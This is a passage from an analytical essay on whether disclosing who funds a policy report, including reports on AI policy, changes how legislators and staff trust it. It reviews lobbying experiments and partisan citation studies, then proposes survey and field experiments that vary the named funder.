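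An earlier experiment in the same legislature is better evidence that insiders can persuade. Briefings on behalf of the caucus raised cosponsorship by about 5 percentage points, or 60 percent. However, Adam Zelizer, who co-wrote the study, says in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he personally briefed about 75 legislators while working for the caucus. A researcher who knows what an experiment is testing may be more persuasive than an ordinary staffer.

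The other three experiments took place in a northeastern state, where professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about education funding. In two of them, every legislator received a request to tweet support for two programs, and a random half of the requests included a one-page research summary. In the first, six of 210 requests without the summary led to a tweet, compared with three of 210 with it. In the second, the numbers were seven and five of 206. In the third, no legislators tweeted, whether or not they had heard from the lobbyist. The results show that a one-page summary seldom gets a legislator to tweet, but they are weak evidence about whether legislators believed the summary, because a legislator can agree with a lobbyist without saying so in public.

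Personal contact may matter more than the information a lobbyist provides. Camp and colleagues cite another study in which lobbying raised legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took their staff to dinner instead of meeting them in the capitol.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Doberstein asked analysts to judge credibility, and an author's name is an obvious cue for that. Cruz asked politicians for their opinion of a policy. Camp and colleagues measured public support, which legislators give for many reasons besides believing a briefing. A source could therefore lose a lot of credibility in Doberstein's test with little visible change in the other two.

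The kind of claim probably matters too. A politician can consider for himself whether denser housing would have the drawbacks a critic mentions, but an analyst has to take an estimate of job losses from a higher minimum wage largely on trust. In AI policy, a legislator can judge the argument that licensing would burden small companies, but she can't check an estimate of how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack. If this explanation is right, funding should reduce the influence of technical forecasts more than that of ordinary arguments, though none of these experiments tested that.

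Familiarity also helps explain why Doberstein's results differ from Cruz's. Doberstein's think tanks had well-known political positions, and their names lowered credibility sharply. Cruz's invented housing association had no reputation and did almost as well as a government agency, though right-wing politicians trusted it about a point less than left-wing politicians did. Many AI policy institutes are more like the invented association, because few officials outside the field know them. They may lose little trust until a controversy or disclosure shapes officials' opinions of them. Disclosing only the funder's name may not be enough, because an official who has never heard of Coefficient Giving learns little from it. A description such as "funded by a Facebook co-founder who worries about AI" would probably have more effect.

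Audiences differ most in whether they want an independent source or one on their side. Provincial analysts, who advise whichever party is in power, gave lower ratings to think tanks on both the left and the right. Congressional staff work for one politician and preferred think tanks that shared their views. The politicians in Cruz's study showed both tendencies. Left-wing politicians rated the bank workers' union at 4.9 and right-wing politicians rated it at 3.9, but each side still trusted the academic and the agency more than interest groups on average.

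Preferring an aligned source can be sensible. Suppose a staffer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a bill fits her senator's goals. An aligned think tank endorses 80 percent of the bills that fit and 20 percent of those that don't, so its endorsement makes her 80 percent sure. A neutral expert judges bills by their overall effects and endorses 60 percent of the bills that fit and 40 percent of those that don't. His endorsement makes her only 60 percent sure, even if he understands the effects better. But the aligned think tank is a poor guide to whether the senator's goals rest on mistaken facts, and the staffer may not notice when she needs help checking those facts.

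Funders may therefore find that career officials respond to a research group's independence, while congressional staff respond to whether it shares their politics. A foundation that funds only left-leaning institutes would have trouble reaching Republican offices, however good the research. This supports Coefficient Giving's argument that right-of-center AI policy groups need right-of-center donors.

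An adviser's position inside the institution may also matter. In interviews described in Issues in Science and Technology's *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, staffers ranked party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above universities, think tanks and nonprofits. If legislators listen to their own staff more than to outsiders, paying for fellows in congressional offices could give a donor more influence than paying for reports. It could also weaken the credibility discount, because a senator may think of a Horizon fellow as staff rather than as someone whose salary a donor pays. The evidence from Camp and colleagues is too uncertain to establish this, but the possibility makes Horizon's promise not to steer fellows' work more important.

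### Research that both parties use

Alignment also affects which research reaches Congress. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* argues that Congress turned to these think tanks as it cut the budgets of its own research bodies. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, found that committees tend to cite think tanks aligned with the party in control. When government documents drew on policy documents based on science, they cited think tanks more than any other source, inside or outside government. Ideological think tanks cited their own side about five times as often as the other.

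The two parties also rely on different scientific papers. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined congressional committee documents and the publications of 121 ideological think tanks. Only 5 to 6 percent of the papers they cited were cited by both sides, compared with the 12 to 13 percent expected if party had no effect on citations. Many papers were cited only once and so couldn't be cited by both sides, but the gap remained among papers with at least two citations. Both parties' committees cited 31 percent of those, against an expected 59 percent, and think tanks on both sides cited 21 percent, against an expected 51 percent.

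Some of this reflects the parties' interest in different subjects, but the gap persisted in documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair of reports on the minimum wage, the left-of-center Urban Institute cited research on who gains and loses income, while the right-of-center Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on employment. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both reports. An official who read only one report could learn accurate findings about either income or employment and miss the other.

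Furnas, LaPira and Wang also found that Democratic committees were about 1.8 times as likely as Republican ones to cite science, and left-leaning think tanks more than five times as likely as right-leaning ones. In their survey of about 3,500 political elites and public servants, 96 percent of Democrats but 64 percent of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has used company money to place AI fellows in Congress, was rated "very trustworthy" on policy by 41 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans. Its reputation therefore protects the program much better among Democrats than among Republicans.

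The study's funders included Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, two progressive organizations that might welcome a finding that Republicans use less science. That is a reason to check the work, which the public data and code make easier. The study's sample of 121 ideological think tanks also excludes centrist ones, which makes the divide look wider.

A follow-up suggests the problem may be worse in AI. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang 2026) found that both sides cited the same computer science paper only 20 to 25 percent as often as expected by chance, compared with about half as often in economics. The papers that both sides cited tended to be older and more prominent, and were less often preprints. AI policy relies heavily on recent preprints, so it may have little research that both parties already accept.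 However, the data end around 2021, before chatbots became a major subject in Congress, and computer science covers much more than AI.

Think tank documents that cited research used by both sides received 37 percent more citations in other policy documents, and the increase was 65 percent for right-of-center think tanks. Better reports may both attract more attention and use better-known research, so an institute might not gain influence by changing its references. But the result suggests that it would lose little influence by citing research the other side accepts.

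### Varying the funder

No published experiment appears to have told government officials who paid for a policy report and measured how this changed their reactions. The closest work on AI policy is a field experiment from late 2021, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024). Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some legislators received a story, such as one about a man wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition, while others received expert facts or only basic information about the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the basic message, and expert facts did about as well. All the emails came from the same partnership, so the experiment can't show whether a different sender or funder would have mattered.

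*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) shows why the missing experiment is important. In the study, 1,713 US local government employees, including a few elected officials, compared hypothetical programs described by 15 randomly varied features. Respondents were 28 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect than one with none. They were only 2 points more likely to recommend a program when the evidence came from a randomized experiment rather than a focus group, a difference that was not statistically significant. They even judged the evidence as more rigorous when the effect was larger.

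This combination is a problem if funders influence findings. Sponsored drug trials tend to report larger effects, and officials who react similarly to sponsored policy research would favor the exaggerated results without checking the methods. Knowing who paid might be the only warning they notice. But the study's 15 features did not include the author or the funder, so it can't show whether officials would use that information.

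Adding a line about the funder to that design would be easy. It would also hide the purpose of the study, because the funder would be one detail among 16. Barrios and colleagues, by contrast, told their respondents that the survey was about conflicts of interest. Suppose 1,700 officials each judged six reports, the funder line had five versions, and officials recommended about 40 percent of the policies. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between two funders, roughly half the effect of a favorable political climate in the existing study. With 436 congressional staffers, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 8 or 9 points.

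The researchers should vary the author separately from the funder. Readers might see the same AI report attributed to either a university center or an independent institute, with funding from either a company or a foundation. If the foundation's name lowered trust in the institute but not in the university center, the university's name would be offsetting distrust of the funder. The reports should also include some claims that readers can judge for themselves and some they can't. Finding out whether Democrats and Republicans react differently would require many more participants, particularly Republicans, who made up only 17 percent of the local officials.

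A field experiment could then test behavior without deceiving anyone. The hypothetical Larch Institute could send legislators the same report in several versions, each truthfully naming a different one of the institute's funders and linking to the full list. Comparing legislators' clicks, requests for briefings and later use of the report across versions would show whether the funder named made a difference.

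The main obstacle to this kind of experiment is the small number of legislators. If 5 percent normally opened the report and naming a funder reduced that by 28 percent, the average loss of trust that Barrios and colleagues measured, researchers would need about 3,300 legislators in each group. Comparing two versions would take nearly all of the country's state legislators. Congress is far too small, so researchers would have to combine results from several mailings or measure something more common than opening a report.
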